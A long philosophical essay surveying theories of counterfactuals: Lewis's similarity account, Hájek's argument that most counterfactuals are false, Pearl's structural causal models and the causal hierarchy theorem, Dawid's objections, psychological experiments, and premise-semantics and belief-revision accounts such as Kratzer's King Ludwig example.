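Samples of gold share a structure that sets them apart from other metals. Lewis's four priorities have no such obvious unity, and people who ordered them differently would be talking about a relation just as physical as ours. Here we do rely on a human standard again, to select one relation from many. Fernandes thinks that this selection needs to be justified and that the relation's role in our reasoning can justify it. She points out that a relation can have a function for us and still be fully real.

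### Caesar in Korea

Quine gave two sentences about Caesar in the Korean War, one saying that he would have used the atom bomb and the other that he would have used catapults. Lewis treats them as a case of vagueness, though they may look like proof that the truth of a counterfactual is relative. Each sentence is true when the vagueness is resolved in a way that suits some conversations, but it is never right to say both in the same conversation.

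When someone in Glasgow says "it is raining" on the phone, the context makes it a claim about Glasgow, and the weather there makes it true or false. Likewise, in a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, the sentence about the bomb is a claim about a man with his character and the weapons of 1950, and its truth depends on his character. If historians found that he had always shrunk from killing civilians, they would have a reason to reject that claim, and talking about catapults instead would not make it true. Quine's pair therefore does not show that truth is relative, since each claim has one right answer once it is clear what the speaker is holding fixed.

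Context can also change whether we hold the past fixed. Lewis borrows a story in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this second line of reasoning back-tracking. He accepts that it can be correct in a conversation that invites it, but says we soon return to the standard reading, on which the quarrel still happened.

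In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists use the standard reading of counterfactuals, which keeps the prediction fixed, and Leong uses a back-tracking one. A realist can say that each side's claims are true on its own reading. But that doesn't settle which claims should guide the agent's choice.

### If the past and the laws allow only one history

Determinism challenges the idea that facts about the world settle counterfactuals, because it seems to make their antecedents impossible. *Special-science counterfactuals* (List 2022) gives the example "if Kennedy had not been assassinated, Johnson would not have become President in 1963". If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world long before 1963 together guaranteed the assassination. To suppose that Kennedy survived, we have to suppose that something broke the laws or that the past was different all the way back. If we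 allow neither, there is no possible world in which he survived, and every counterfactual that supposes he did is true by default, including "if Kennedy had survived, aliens would have invaded in 1964".

Lewis lets the laws be broken, but only briefly and in one place. Others, including Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, let the early universe differ slightly instead. They have to explain why their view doesn't imply that someone who chooses coffee over tea this morning affects what happened before her birth.

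List thinks that many counterfactuals avoid the problem because they belong to sciences other than fundamental physics. An economist who asks what inflation would have been without a rise in interest rates is considering possible states of the economy. A full description of the economy doesn't specify the positions of its particles. Two physical states can therefore agree on every economic fact and still develop, under the same deterministic laws, into different economic futures, so the economic facts allow more than one future even if the physical facts allow only one.

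List treats the possibilities at each level as real, arguing that our best explanations need them, so he would reject the objection that these forks exist only because economists ignore the particles. A realist who finds this extravagant can still accept that the question determines the level of description, much as the conversation about Caesar determines what to hold fixed, and that facts at that level make the answer right or wrong.

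### Laws, entropy and probability

Lewis ended his paper by regretting that he couldn't connect his asymmetries with the asymmetry of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder and increases towards the future. David Albert and Loewer later developed accounts that make this connection and need no miracles. Their accounts distinguish a macrostate, which describes things on a large scale, from a microstate, which gives the exact state of every particle. Many microstates fit any one macrostate.

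Fernandes describes these accounts as combining the laws of motion with two assumptions. One is the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The other is a probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning. To evaluate a counterfactual, we keep the large-scale state of the world at the time of the antecedent, except where the antecedent requires a change, and work out how probable the consequent is. Loewer applies this to decisions, which he takes to be too small to show up in the macrostate. Nixon's decision can then differ while the room, the tapes and the records of earlier events stay the same.

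This replaces Lewis's list of priorities with quantities that physicists already use. But it also allows lawful but extremely improbable large-scale events, because it holds the surroundings fixed no matter how unlikely they made the antecedent. Fernandes objects to this. Suppose your friend Clare met you at a café, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't turned up. Something would have delayed her, and you would probably have received a message explaining why. If we hold everything fixed until the last second, we have to imagine her inexplicably swerving past the door instead.

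On Fernandes's own proposal, we go back to the latest time at which Clare's arrival and her absence both had a probability as close as possible to one half, given the history of the world up to then. This may take us back several hours, to when she might have slipped in the bath. We then ask how probable the consequent is, given that history and her absence. The accident then depends on her later absence, in the sense that her absence would be evidence of the accident.

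That is useful to someone waiting at the café, but not to Clare if she is standing outside and deciding whether to go in. Walking away would not make her have slipped in the bath. Fernandes argues that Lewis, Albert and Loewer went wrong by expecting one relation to guide both kinds of reasoning:

- For evidence, we need to keep the usual laws and regularities, so we have to allow a normal run-up to the antecedent, and the run-up changes the past.
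- For control, we need to rule out any dependence of the past on what we do, so there can be no run-up at all.

Lewis compromised on a short run-up that starts with a small miracle. He couldn't remove the run-up altogether, because a match lying a foot from the box would then have to cross the gap instantly. Fernandes thinks this compromise serves neither purpose well, because the miracle makes Lewis's counterfactuals unreliable as evidence and the run-up still lets some of the past depend on the present.

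She uses counterfactuals only to explain evidence, and explains control with a separate account of causation. On her view, whether a counterfactual is true doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has. But her account of control appeals to norms of reasonable deliberation. So even if facts about the world settle what an absence would indicate, we may still need the deliberator's standpoint to say what a choice would bring about.

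### Are most counterfactuals false?

A different problem arises if the world is not deterministic. Alan Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, considers a coin that nobody will ever toss. If the toss would be a matter of chance, he says, it is false that the coin would land heads if tossed, because nothing settles how it would land. He thinks this claim is still false when the chance of tails is one in a million. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that there is some such chance in almost every case. If you were to jump, there would be a minute chance that you wouldn't come down. So "if you were to jump, you would come down" is false, and so are most of the counterfactuals that people utter.

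The natural response is that a high enough chance is good enough. Hájek's argument against this runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an outcome would happen whenever its chance would be at least 0.999999.
2. Imagine 100 million tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.999999 each time. By step 1, the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on for every toss.
3. If each of them would land heads, then all of them would.
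4. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It is therefore almost certain that at least one toss would land tails, and by step 1, at least one would.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can choose a more biased coin and toss it more often. Hájek rejects step 1 and keeps the principle behind step 3, which lets us combine two things that would happen under the same supposition. He explains our contrary intuitions by saying that these counterfactuals are false but appropriate to assert.

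Hájek insists that the chances exist whether or not we pay attention to them, so on his view the world does settle most counterfactuals, by making them false. This doesn't support the view that counterfactuals depend on us. His argument is more damaging to Lewis's method, since Lewis tested his ranking against judgements that Hájek thinks are mostly mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Karen Lewis holds that ordinary conversations exclude remote quantum possibilities as irrelevant, so "you would come down" is true in them. Critics answer that she must then either deny that you would have any chance of staying up, which contradicts the physics, or say that something can have a chance of happening without it being true that it might happen. Stefánsson suggests that there are basic facts, or "counterfacts", about how an untossed coin would land, although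 we can't know them. This is a stronger realism than Lewis's, and Hájek rejects it in *contra counterfactism*. He had already said in his earlier draft that any fact that would make a chance process go one way is wholly mysterious.

Fernandes offers a more modest reply that puts the probability into the consequent. On this view, it is strictly true that if you jumped, you would very probably come down, and the plain "would" approximates this. The drawback is that we can no longer always combine approximate truths. Someone who went to a party might be likely to dance and likely to drink wine, but unlikely to do both. The probabilistic versions avoid Hájek's objection, and his own argument relies on them, since it starts from what the chance of heads would be if someone tossed the coin. They are also enough for the student deciding whether to study, who compared her chances of passing and didn't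 need to assume that she would certainly pass.

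## The case that they are calculated from a causal model

To put a probability into the consequent, as Fernandes suggests, we need a way to calculate it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method in which we describe a situation with a set of equations, then answer a counterfactual by changing one equation and solving the rest. A computer can do this, so one commenter on *$1000 USD prize* told Leong that his puzzle was a solved problem.

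### Mary and the die

Darmani (2022), in *What is a counterfactual*, explains the method with a casino game. Mary picks a number, the dealer rolls a die, and she wins if the two numbers differ by at most one. In one round she picks 2 and loses, but we don't see the die. Would she have won if she had picked 4? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden facts from what happened. Mary would have won on a 1, 2 or 3, so the die showed 4, 5 or 6.
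2. Action: change her pick to 4 and leave the die alone.
3. Prediction: work out the result. She wins if the die showed 4 or 5 and loses if it showed 6, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3.

Before the roll, a player who picks 4 has only a 1/2 chance of winning. The higher figure comes from what we learned by watching Mary lose.

The equations that describe such a case form a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

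- background variables, *U*, whose values come from outside the model (here, the die);
- observed variables (Mary's pick and the result);
- a function for each observed variable, which gives its value from the values of other variables (here, the rule for winning, and whatever leads Mary to pick a number);
- a probability for each setting of the background variables.

An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions as they were. To find the probability that *Y* would have been *y* if *X* had been *x*, given some evidence, we add up the probabilities of two groups of settings and divide:

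P(*Y* would have been *y* | evidence) = P(settings of *U* that fit the evidence and give *y* once *X* is set to *x*) ÷ P(settings of *U* that fit the evidence)

For Mary, this is 2/6 divided by 3/6.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented disease to show how to answer three kinds of question with one model. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant people survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant people and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population.

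| Activity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of those who took the drug survived, and how many of those who didn't? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took the drug, and how many if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated people who died, how many would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

The people who took the drug did better because the doctors chose the right patients, and giving it to everyone would be a disaster. The last answer shows that the doctors were also right to withhold it from nearly all the people who died without it.

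Philosophers also count the questions about doing as counterfactuals, since they are about what would happen if someone acted. Statisticians usually reserve the word for the questions about imagining, which combine a supposition with evidence about what actually happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) calls these questions retrospective, a useful name because most of the problems with Pearl's method arise only for them.

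### Is the circle gone?

Darmani told Leong that counterfactuals aren't circular, because they break down into two simpler operations, prediction and intervention. (Abduction is prediction run backwards, from a result to what produced it.) Leong replied that both operations seem to need counterfactuals, because we imagine several outcomes when we predict, and when we say that we could either intervene or not, we mention two options, only one of which will happen.

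Darmani answered by reducing both operations to things a computer does. Prediction is a conditional probability, which is one probability divided by another, and intervention means replacing one line of a program. Suppose that it rains half the time, and that a sprinkler runs only when it isn't raining. We see the sprinkler running and ask whether the grass would have been wet without it. We write a program with two gardens that share the same weather, and fix the sprinkler in the second garden to "off". Then we run the program many times and throw away the runs in which the first sprinkler stayed off. In the remaining runs, we count how often the grass in the second garden is wet, and the count is zero.

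This procedure doesn't require the concept "would". But Leong had already granted that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols, and he can still ask why we should use this program for the garden rather than another.

Suppose a lamp has always been on when its switch was down and off when its switch was up. "Lamp = switch" and "switch = lamp" fit these observations equally well. If we use the first equation and set the switch to "up", the lamp goes off. If we use the second, setting the switch deletes the only equation that connects it with the lamp, so the lamp stays on. We choose the first because we think moving the switch would change the lamp, while unscrewing the bulb would not move the switch. So we need some counterfactuals, or some causal knowledge, to write the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues write them with arrows for this reason, and assume that each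 mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. They add that they don't intend their talk of manipulation to be reductive.

Pearl's method therefore computes the answers to harder questions, such as the one about Mary, from simple claims about what would happen if someone moved a switch. This is progress, and it resembles Woodward's way of learning one causal claim from others. But it answers Leong only if he meant that counterfactual reasoning can never make progress.

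Another commenter on Leong's announcement thought he had the order wrong. On this view, the world contains a real causal system, and counterfactuals are altered copies of it that we make to ask questions about it. Counterfactuals then depend on causation, not the other way round, so there is no circle among counterfactuals. I think this is the best reply for someone who relies on Pearl, but it takes causation for granted, so it won't satisfy anyone who explains causation in terms of counterfactuals.

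Leong also objected that Pearl's method gives the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem, because intervening on the choice doesn't change the earlier prediction. Darmani suggested a different model, in which the agent first decides what kind of chooser to be and the predictor then fills the boxes accordingly. The three steps work equally well on either model, so we can't use them to decide which one to draw.

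### One trial, two stories

Even when everyone agrees on the variables and on the direction of the arrows, experiments may not settle the equations. Suppose that researchers assign a treatment at random. *X* is 1 for patients who get it and 0 for the rest, and *Y* is 1 for those who recover. *U* is a hidden factor that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. Consider two models:

- In the first, *Y* = *U*. The treatment does nothing, and the coin alone decides who recovers.
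- In the second, *Y* = *X* XOR *U*, which means that *Y* is 1 when exactly one of *X* and *U* is 1. The treatment cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

| Hidden factor | First model, treated | First model, untreated | Second model, treated | Second model, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* = 0 | no recovery | no recovery | recovery | no recovery |
| *U* = 1 | recovery | recovery | no recovery | recovery |

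In both models, half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated ones, so a trial that records only treatment and recovery cannot distinguish them, however many patients it enrols. The models differ on whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment. In the first model her hidden factor must be 1, so she would have, while in the second it must be 0, so she would not.

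Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a similar pair of models, adapted from Pearl, and ask whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived if his doctors had not treated him. He would have died anyway in one model but lived in the other, so the choice of model could determine whether anyone is to blame.

Darmani's casino also provides such a pair. Some dealers always roll with the same hand, while others switch hands depending on the number the player picks. Switching doesn't change how often anyone wins, so an observer with records from a thousand tables could not tell which dealers switch. But if Mary's dealer switches, a pick of 4 would have led to a different roll. We can learn nothing about that roll from her loss, so her chance of winning would have been 1/2 instead of 2/3.

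### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such pairs are typical. They treat seeing, doing and imagining as three layers of a hierarchy. A higher layer collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. For example, if imagining collapsed into doing, anyone with the results of every possible experiment could answer every retrospective question. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

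The proof for the top two layers changes a model slightly. It takes two settings of the hidden variables that lead to different responses and swaps those responses with some small probability. The swap doesn't change the results of any experiment, but it changes how a patient's response to one treatment relates to the same patient's response to another. This works in nearly every model because it requires only some probabilistic relationship between the variables.

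Some of the exceptions are familiar, however. If every treated patient recovers and no untreated patient does, only one account of the individual patients fits the results, and a treated patient who recovered would certainly not have recovered without treatment. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that any fully deterministic model produces a collapse. Real mechanisms aren't drawn at random, and people make locks and light switches as close to deterministic as they can.

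The theorem also concerns only exact answers, and a trial can narrow the range of possible answers without determining one exactly. Suppose that 99 per cent of treated patients in a trial recover and 1 per cent of untreated ones do. The treatment must then make the difference for at least 98 per cent of patients, so at least 98 of every 99 treated patients who recovered would not have recovered without it. The trial in the coin example leaves open every answer from "certainly" to "certainly not", but many trials leave a much narrower range.

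*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) presents a different kind of exception. It treats a language model, a program that generates text, as a causal model in which causes don't fully determine their effects. All three layers then give the same distributions, at least for suppositions about the root variable, which has no causes in the model. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the three kinds of claim have the same meaning. A counterfactual is still about what might have happened, even if we can get its probability from observations.

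Bareinboim and colleagues assume that the truth of a counterfactual is not relative to a model, since they begin with a true model and ask how much of it can be learned from the data. The theorem then implies only that we may be unable to discover what would have happened. In the casino, somebody could settle the question about Mary by watching the dealer's hands. In the trial, if the hidden factor turned out to be a gene, researchers could run the trial again on carriers alone, and the two models would predict different results.

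The argument for relativity also needs the premise that nothing in the world makes one of the two models correct. That is plausible if *U* stands for a chance event that happens only after the patient takes the drug. Then, as with Hájek's untossed coin, perhaps nothing settles how the event would have gone if she had not taken it. But Hájek would call both verdicts about the patient false, while a relativist needs each to be true in its own framework. The theorem supports neither position over the other.

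### Choosing among models that fit

Answering a retrospective question requires assumptions that the data don't supply. According to Ibeling and Icard, researchers can defend such an assumption by appealing to background or expert knowledge, or by arguing that it excludes only a negligible part of the possible models.

In the coin trial, an assumption of the first kind could come from a chemist who tells us that the drug cannot harm anyone. This rules out the second model, in which half the patients recover only if they are not treated. If the drug harms nobody, any patients it cured would raise the recovery rate. The rate doesn't rise, so the drug cures nobody, and the treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. But "the drug cannot harm anyone" is itself a claim about what would have happened to each patient without it. Bareinboim and colleagues quote Nancy Cartwright's adage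 about inferring causes from statistics, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Evidently, counterfactual conclusions likewise require counterfactual assumptions.

Recent work tries to state explicitly what each answer depends on. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that share a history but differ about interventions, and measures how far one must go beyond that history to tell them apart. It also specifies which interventions it allows, because causal claims depend on what counts as an intervention. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for counterfactuals and concedes that nobody can check them against the real world without assumptions. Such work makes it easier to see why two people disagree about a patient, though one may still reasonably reject the other's assumptions.

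### Dawid's proposal to do without them

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks we should mostly stop asking retrospective questions. *Counterfactual Spaces* reports that, in work that began around 2000, he separated the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Someone with a headache who wonders whether to take an aspirin is asking about the effects of a cause. Someone whose headache has gone and who wonders whether the aspirin cured it is asking about the cause of an effect. Dawid argues that the first person needs only the probabilities of relief with and without the aspirin, and that considering what would have happened under the treatment not taken is unnecessary and may mislead.

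The student deciding whether to study is in the same position as the first person, and two models like the pair above would give her the same chances of passing. So if Dawid is right, the theorem's gap between doing and imagining doesn't affect her choice.

Pearl and his collaborators have proposed that doctors should consider both the outcome a patient gets and the outcome the patient would have had under the other treatment. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's counterfactual analysis of whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

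Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients survive without a drug and 60 survive with it. These figures fit a drug that saves 10 people and kills nobody, but they also fit one that saves 30 and kills 20 who would otherwise have lived. A doctor who counts a death she causes as twice as bad as one she fails to prevent will give the first drug to everyone. She will withhold the second, because 20 deaths counted twice outweigh 30 lives saved, and 10 more people in every 100 will die as a result. Dawid's doctor compares 60 with 50 and prescribes the drug in both cases.

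*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes more generally that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under the policy the counterfactual approach recommends. This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't show that the approach is meaningless. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may accept the extra deaths, and the paper grants that the choice of what to value remains highly subjective. The doctor's worse problem is that she can't tell from the trial which of the two drugs she has.

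Bareinboim and colleagues reply to Dawid's scepticism that once we accept that a structural causal model can represent some part of the world, all three layers exist for it, whether or not we know much about the model. The mechanisms in the patient's body determine the answer to the retrospective question.

Trial data give some further support. From the figures of 60 and 50, we can infer that at least 10 of every 100 patients would live with the drug and die without it. It would be odd if data could establish this much about a meaningless claim. Dawid can answer that the inference assumes what he doubts, that each patient has a definite outcome under the treatment not given. His doubt is reasonable if outcomes are partly a matter of chance, but his case is weaker when we know the mechanism well, as with the lock. We don't need a repeatable experiment to know that yesterday's wrong combination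 would have been right with its last digit changed. Courts also have to ask whether a drug killed someone, and they can't settle that from probabilities for future patients alone.

### How people do the calculation

Psychologists have tested whether people reason in anything like Pearl's three steps. In 2015 Lucas and Kemp proposed that people perform the first step only partway. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, explain the proposal with an example. Cooking bacon tends to set off a smoke detector, which tends to annoy the neighbours, but the neighbours have a 20 per cent chance of being annoyed by something else. One day all three things happen. This raises the probability that something else was annoying them from 20 to 27 per cent. In Pearl's method, we keep the 27 per cent when we ask whether they would have been annoyed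 without the alarm. Lucas and Kemp take a weighted average of the two figures:

probability in the imagined case = *s* × (probability given what happened) + (1 − *s*) × (probability beforehand)

The weight *s* is the stability parameter. Setting it to 1 gives Pearl's method, while setting it to 0 means the reasoner ignores what actually happened. At 0.5, the neighbours' chance of being annoyed without the alarm is about 24 per cent.

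Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students in New York about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C can each cause D. Each student had to answer 11 questions about this system correctly before making 56 judgements. Some were ordinary predictions, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. Others were counterfactuals about particular mice, such as how likely a mouse with all four hormones would have been to have A if B "had been observed to be absent". The rest were about which hormone was responsible for D.

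Lucas and Kemp's model fitted about 40 per cent of the students best. A new model fitted another 29 per cent best and did almost as well overall. In this model, people start from the actual state of the hidden factors and mentally sample a limited number of alternatives. A baseline that treats counterfactuals as ordinary predictions was best for 21 per cent. The median value of *s* was 0.264, so the actual mouse had only about a quarter of the weight, but students' values ranged from almost 0 to above 0.75. The two leading models had correlations of about 0.95 with the average judgements, but for the counterfactual judgements of individual students the average correlation was only 0.64.

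These questions invited the students to reason backwards, from the absence of B to whether A was present, so the results don't show how people reason about interventions. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews experiments on interventions. Participants watched animations in which ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there, and another judged whether A caused B to go through. Across 18 animations, the two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.96.

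The correlation could have arisen because the collisions looked different, so the experimenters made pairs of clips with identical collisions and varied only what would have happened without ball A, for example by blocking B's original path in one clip. Participants said that A had prevented B from going through the gate when the path was clear, but not when something would have blocked B anyway. Eye-tracking gave more direct evidence. Participants who had to judge causes or counterfactuals made about a quarter of their rapid eye movements (27 and 24 per cent) to places along the path that B would have taken alone, compared with 8 per cent for those who judged only where B had actually gone.

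Gerstenberg explains these results with a model in which people remove ball A from a mental simulation, run the simulation forward with some random error, and see how often the result changes. If ball B misses in three simulations out of four, they are 75 per cent confident that A made the difference. People also consider how the result came about, so the model needs a second test. When A knocks B into a third ball, which then goes through the gate, people give B considerable credit even if they think the third ball would have gone in without it.

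Experiments like these can show that people calculate counterfactuals from something like a causal model, and that they can do so without a definition of "would", but not that their answers are correct. The experimenters can check answers about the balls independently by running the clip again without ball A. They have no such check for the mice, so the spread in *s* is hard to interpret. A student with a low *s* may be reasoning badly, or she may be imagining that chance operates afresh in the altered case, as it does when Mary's dealer switches hands, while a student with a high *s* holds the original chance outcome fixed. Both had learned that A "usually" causes B. From that they could infer how often the hidden factors allow A to cause B, but not whether those factors would have stayed the same in that particular mouse.

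## The case that they report what follows from revised beliefs

The students who judged the mice differed in how much of what actually happened they kept in the imagined case. On a view older than Pearl's, every counterfactual depends on a decision about what to keep. We add the antecedent to our beliefs, give up enough of them to restore consistency, and report what follows.

### The Ramsey test

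The idea comes from a footnote by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1994), in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, quote it. Ramsey considered two people who are arguing about whether *q* will happen if *p* does, and who are both in doubt about *p*. He said that they are adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and arguing about *q* on that basis. If one of them is certain that *p* is false, Ramsey thought, the question means nothing to him except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. So the recipe did not cover the unstruck match. In 1968 Stalnaker extended it to such cases:

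1. Add the antecedent hypothetically to your beliefs.
2. Adjust your other beliefs until they are consistent with it.
3. See whether the consequent is then true.

Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. Stalnaker soon replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, but others kept the beliefs and tried to work out how to do step 2.

Nicholas Rescher took up that problem in his 1964 book *Hypothetical Reasoning*. As *An amendment* describes it, he proposed a way of reasoning from a set of hypotheses that may include both some of our beliefs and others that contradict them. Since a contradiction entails everything, we can use only part of such a set at a time. The natural part to use is a maximal consistent subset, which is consistent but would become inconsistent if we added any other member of the set. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses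 several kinds of consequence defined by these subsets. A "strong" consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a "weak" one follows from at least one. (No consistent subset contains an antecedent that contradicts itself, so such antecedents need separate treatment.)

### King Ludwig's flag

An example in Kratzer's *An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought* (1989) shows how much this leaves open. King Ludwig of Bavaria often spends his weekends at Leoni Castle. He is always there when the flag is up and the lights are on. Today somebody has left the lights on, but the flag is down and the king is away. Kratzer considers what would be true if the flag were up.

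We have to give up "the flag is down", but the remaining beliefs are still inconsistent with the supposition. If the flag is up, then the rule about the king, "the lights are on" and "the king is away" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

| What we keep | What we give up | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, and the lights being on | The king's absence | The king would be in the castle |
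| The rule, and the king's absence | The lights being on | The lights would be out |
| The lights being on, and the king's absence | The rule | The king would be away with the flag up and the lights on |

Each row is a maximal consistent subset, and we have no logical reason to prefer one to another. If we accept only strong consequences, we learn that exactly two of the three beliefs would still be true, but not whether the king would be at home. If we accept weak ones, we can conclude both that he would be at home and that he would be away.

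Kratzer thinks the king would clearly be in the castle and the lights would still be on. To explain why, we need a rule for choosing.

### Priority for laws

In *Partition and Revision*, Kratzer starts from the analysis she had found most intuitive since her earlier work. We consider every way of adding as many facts to the antecedent as consistency permits, and the counterfactual is true if the consequent follows each time. Linguists call such theories premise semantics. Kratzer's uses facts where the Ramsey test uses beliefs, so it is a theory of when counterfactuals are true.

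The analysis fails if every true statement counts as a separate fact. Suppose Paula is buying a pound of apples. Then it is true that either she is buying apples or the moon is falling. That statement is compatible with the supposition that she isn't buying apples, and together they imply that the moon is falling. So on this analysis, if Paula weren't buying apples, the moon might be falling. Parry used the same argument against Goodman.

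Kratzer's remedy is a relation she calls lumping. A true statement lumps another if every part of the actual world that makes the first true also makes the second true. Anyone who keeps the first must then keep the second. Only Paula's purchase makes the statement about the apples or the moon true, so we can't keep that statement while supposing that she isn't buying apples.

She also uses lumping to explain a case that causes trouble for ordinary similarity. A keeper at Hamburg zoo left open the door of a compound of zebras, giraffes and gazelles, and a zebra escaped. If a different animal had escaped, it might have been a gazelle, even though another zebra's escape would have made the world more like ours. "A zebra escaped" is true only because that particular zebra did, so we give up both facts together but keep the separate fact that the door was open.

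In the King Ludwig example, Kratzer distinguishes laws from accidental generalisations. She interprets a law so that every true statement lumps it, so anyone who keeps any fact must also keep the law, and the rule about the king can't be given up. To exclude the lights going out, she points out that the rule and the king's absence together imply "the flag is down or the lights are out". Since the lights are in fact on, this is true only because the flag is down. Keeping it would mean keeping the flag down, which contradicts the supposition.

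A parallel argument seems to exclude the answer Kratzer wants. The rule and the lights being on imply "the flag is down or the king is in the castle". Since the king is away, only the lowered flag makes this true. Kratzer finds nothing dangerous in this case, but her rules don't seem to block the argument. Veltman (2005), in *Making Counterfactual Assumptions*, cites a more general result from other work, that Kratzer's formal theory leads to triviality, and offers a replacement.

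### Facts that stand and fall together

Veltman also keeps the laws but handles particular facts differently. He says that when we give up a fact, we should also give up whatever depended on it and keep as many independent facts as we can.

In a case devised by Pavel Tichý, Jones always wears a hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears one or not at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing his hat. The Ramsey test seems to imply that he would have been wearing it if the weather had been fine, because his wearing a hat is consistent with fine weather. But he is wearing it because the weather is bad, so once we suppose that the weather is fine, we have no reason to keep the assumption that he is wearing the hat.

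Now suppose that Jones flips a coin each morning before he opens the curtains. If it lands heads, he will wear his hat in fine weather, and if it lands tails, he won't. Today it landed heads. In this version we should say that he would have been wearing his hat if the weather had been fine, because we keep the result of the toss and work out what follows from it.

Veltman makes this precise with what he calls a basis, a smallest set of facts that determines all the others, given the laws. In the second version, the basis is the bad weather and the heads. We replace the bad weather with fine weather and apply the rule about the coin. The hat isn't in the basis, so we don't have to decide whether to keep it.

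For King Ludwig, the basis is that the lights are on and the king is away, since with the rule these imply that the flag is down. If we suppose the flag is up, we have to give up one of them, and Veltman's theory doesn't determine which. He accepts this result and supports it with another story. Three sisters share a bed that holds only two. Billie and Carol are in it, and Ann is on the floor. If Ann had been in bed, Carol would not necessarily have been on the floor, since it might have been Billie. Yet the story has the same logical form as Kratzer's. Carol is on the floor whenever Ann and Billie are in bed, just as the king is in the castle whenever the flag is up and the lights are on.

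Veltman concedes that if Kratzer is right about the king, his theory leaves out some crucial factor. A referee suggested what it might be, using a case in which Carol is invisible. A parent who looks in and sees Ann on the floor and Billie in bed might well say "if Ann had been in bed, Carol would have been on the floor". Here we keep what we can see and adjust our opinion about what we can't. The flag and the lights are likewise visible signs of where the king is.

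Kratzer also describes a case in which we give up the rule. You and I are walking past the castle, and I say "suppose I hoisted the flag". That would not bring the king back. She says we now treat the rule as an accidental generalisation, because I could break it with a single action. Laws of nature are more robust. If I closed the switch in a working circuit, we would expect the light to come on, not a breach of the laws of electricity.

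The facts about the castle are the same in both of Kratzer's cases, but we imagine the flag going up in different ways. We keep the rule if we imagine that the staff raised the flag as usual, and give it up if we imagine that a passer-by did. This choice depends on our beliefs about what causes flags to go up, and those beliefs are not among the four statements we started with. Neither the form of the statements nor a general preference for laws can replace them.

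Going back to closeness between worlds doesn't avoid the choice either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis showed that Kratzer's premise semantics is equivalent to a theory that ranks worlds by closeness, if the ranking may leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. Whether we choose which premises to keep or which worlds are closest, we need a reason for the choice.

### Ranking beliefs

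In the 1980s Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed a general theory of belief revision. They represented a person's state of belief as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from it, and studied how the set should change when the person accepts something new. She can add the new sentence if it is consistent with the old ones, but otherwise she has to give something up. One way to decide what to give up is to rank her beliefs by their entrenchment, Gärdenfors's term for how reluctant she is to lose them.

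Isaac Levi gives a related account in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* (1988). He holds that a person who supposes something she believes to be false first gives up her belief that it is false, losing as little valuable information as possible, and then adds the supposition. The order matters to him because a person regards everything she fully believes as true, so adding a supposition that contradicts her beliefs would mean deliberately introducing what she considers an error.

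A simplified procedure shows what difference a ranking makes. A reasoner starts with the supposition, goes through her beliefs from the most entrenched to the least, and keeps each one that is consistent with what she already has. Marta and Felix both know the story of King Ludwig. Marta ranks the rule first, then the lights, then the king's absence. When she supposes that the flag is up, she keeps the rule and the belief that the lights are on, and has to give up the belief that the king is away. So she says that if the flag were up, the king would be in the castle. Felix ranks the king's absence above the lights, so he gives up the belief that the lights are on and says that if the flag were up, the king would still be away.

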